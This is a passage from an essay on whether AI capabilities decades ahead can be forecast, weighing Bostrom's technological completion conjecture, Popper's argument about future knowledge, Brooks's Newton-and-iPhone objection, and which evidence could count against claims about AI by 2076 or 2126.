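Predictions don't necessarily become less accurate as they look further ahead. Bostrom compares this kind of prediction to a journey. We may have no idea where a traveller will be after one hour, yet know that she will have arrived after five.

Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be physically possible but so difficult that nobody ever develops it, however long they try. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even while other research goes on. Human cloning might be an example, since governments have discouraged it. Bostrom thinks neglected technologies tend to get developed eventually, because general progress makes them so easy that a tiny effort is enough. The conjecture applies only if research continues, so a catastrophe or a permanent halt to research would make it irrelevant even if it were true.

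The conjecture covers only whether people obtain a capability. Airlines' decision to give up supersonic flight doesn't count against it, because Concorde flew.

Even if AI will eventually reach human level, it may not do so by 2076. If researchers had the same nonzero chance of reaching it each year, they would almost certainly succeed given enough time, but their chance of succeeding by 2076 would depend on how large that yearly chance was.

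| Chance each year | By 2076 | By 2126 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 99% | Practically certain |
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% | Practically certain |

Bostrom's conjecture fits both rows equally well. Someone who accepts it completely could still bet heavily against human-level AI by 2126.

People sometimes treat the conclusion of Bostrom's conjecture as a reason to stop arguing about AI policy. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, published a post called "The future of AI is already written". Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that people can still speed up some technologies and hold back others. This is compatible with the conjecture, which concerns the capabilities people end up with and doesn't fix the order in which they develop them. Over fifty years, that order might matter more than which capabilities people end up with.

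### Popper: nobody can know tomorrow's discoveries today

Everything so far assumes that researchers will discover things that nobody yet knows. The philosopher Karl Popper thought this made such forecasts impossible for strictly logical reasons. His target was historicism, his name for theories such as Marxism that claim to predict history scientifically. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, an essay on his book *The Poverty of Historicism*, quotes the argument from its 1957 preface. In short:

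1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.

Popper's reason for the second step was that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had clearly understood how the internet would work, that understanding would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper also developed a proof that no predictor, human or machine, can work out its own future results by scientific methods. The biologist John Maynard Smith found that point reasonable when he reviewed Popper's later book *The Open Universe* in the *London Review of Books*.

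Popper thought some social predictions were still possible, such as economists' predictions of what would happen under given conditions. His argument applies only as far as events depend on new knowledge, but progress in AI depends almost entirely on new knowledge.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever people don't know yet, nobody has it now. By the same reasoning, a professor could tell a class that they won't know some of the exam answers, because nobody can know an answer they don't know. But that doesn't show that the exam contains any questions the class can't answer.

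For AI, I find it more useful to distinguish predicting that someone will find a way to do something from knowing how to do it. Mises Wire mentions people who foresaw television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to make a set. Most mathematicians expect the Riemann hypothesis to be true, though no one has proved it. Drexler draws a similar line between science and engineering. Engineers correctly predicted how sharp the Voyager spacecraft's pictures of Saturn's rings would be while the cameras were still drawings, but scientists couldn't predict what the pictures would show.

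Popper's argument works against a detailed forecast of the methods behind AI in 2076, but it doesn't rule out a forecast of what AI will be able to do. It does make those capabilities hard to date, because the date depends on how hard the missing discoveries are, and nobody can be sure of that before making them. This uncertainty doesn't make forecasting impossible, since Farmer and Lafond's method gave useful cost forecasts up to 20 years ahead without predicting any specific invention.

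Forecasters could avoid the difficulty by leaving out the date, but then no number of decades without the predicted change would prove them wrong. The Soviet theorist Nikolai Bukharin, for example, held that Marxism could predict the direction of social change but not its timing, according to Jordan's *Philosophy and Ideology* (1963).

### Brooks: nobody knows the limits of magic

Rodney Brooks (2017) raises a different objection by imagining Isaac Newton with an iPhone. Newton sees it glow, play church music and display his own *Principia*. Because he can't explain how it works, he can't tell what its limits are. He might suppose that it will work forever without recharging, because a prism does, or wonder whether it can turn lead into gold.

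Brooks thinks we are in Newton's position with regard to AI far more advanced than ours. When he doubts a claim about what such AI will do, people tell him he doesn't understand how powerful it will be. Nobody can refute that, because nobody knows the limits of a machine that doesn't exist. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), the edited version published by MIT Technology Review, he calls this reply "a faith-based argument, not a scientific argument".

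We can reason from physics, which we know much better than Newton did. Drexler points out that until the twentieth century nobody understood why solids are solid or why the Sun shines, whereas the laws that govern ordinary matter now seem well established. A physicist who saw a device from 2126 could be fairly confident that it needed a source of energy and couldn't send messages faster than light. The forum essay *Is Molecular Nanotechnology “Scientific”?* argues that it is silly to dismiss nanotechnology just because nobody has seen a working example, since critics can look for a flaw in the reasoning from known physics. The essay still calls the possibility of such machines "merely a best guess".

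This only partly answers Brooks, because the physical limits are so loose that most of what people argue about falls well inside them. For example, we can't use Landauer's principle to determine whether an AI could talk anyone into anything or predict an election a year ahead.

Brooks's objection is much weaker against forecasts of human-level AI. We know what people can do, so we can check whether a machine does it. Brooks agrees that human-level AI is possible in principle, but he suspects that people may not be clever enough to build it.

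In his 2017 essay, Brooks also made the testable claim that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. He offered this as a sign of how far AI was from improving itself. Nine years later, AI does most of the work in Google DeepMind's code changes. Brooks was probably right about AI at the time, but the example shows how quickly such a gap can close.

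### What could count against a claim about 2076 or 2126?

Evidence counts against a claim if we would be less likely to see it were the claim true. For a claim *C* and evidence *E*,

P(*E* | *C*) < P(*E* | not *C*).

If no possible *E* satisfies this, no evidence can count against the claim, so nobody can learn anything by checking it. The table applies the test to five claims.

| Claim | What would count against it |
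|---|---|
| A training run in 2076 will use 10⁶¹ operations | Landauer's limit already does, unless computers stop erasing bits |
| By 2076 machines will be able to do every mental task people can | Vast increases in computing power with little improvement at work AI does badly, or signs that the brain needs far more than 10²¹ operations a second |
| No machine will match people at every mental task by 2126 | Success at tasks that sceptics named in advance as out of reach |
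| Machines will match people eventually, if research continues | Only a good argument that it is impossible |
| AI in 2126 will be too powerful for us to describe its limits | Nothing |

Missing a predicted date such as 2030 would be only weak evidence against the claim that AI will be able to do every mental task by 2076. Suppose a forecaster follows Erdil in spreading the probability evenly over the remaining orders of magnitude. If 15 remain, the chance of success by 2076 is 87 percent. If the next three pass without success, 12 remain, ten of which would be reached before 2076, so the chance drops only to 10/12, or 83 percent. If 19 remain at the start, it drops from 68 percent to 63.

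That happens partly because the calculation records only success or failure, not partial progress. Epoch AI's staff could keep giving new models tasks from their own daily work, on which the best models still fall short. If computing power grew another thousandfold and models still fell just as far short, that would be much stronger evidence against human-level AI by 2076 than a missed date. If the gap closed, that would support the claim, though less strongly for untested kinds of work.

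The sceptic's claim about 2126 is also hard to refute because it concerns every mental task, so one lasting exception is enough to make it true. The Riemann proof is only weak evidence against it, because AI was already strong in mathematics. Success at work that depends on judgment, with no quick way to check the answer, would be stronger evidence.

People who claim that future AI will be indescribably powerful could make the claim testable by naming a task, a standard of performance and a limit on resources. They might predict, for example, that by 2126 a machine using no more than 20 watts will learn an unfamiliar trade from as much experience as an apprentice gets. Landauer's limit allows this, and human brains already do it on about that much power. Researchers can already measure how much energy and training data their systems need for a given skill. If neither amount fell over the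 next twenty years, the prediction would look much less likely.
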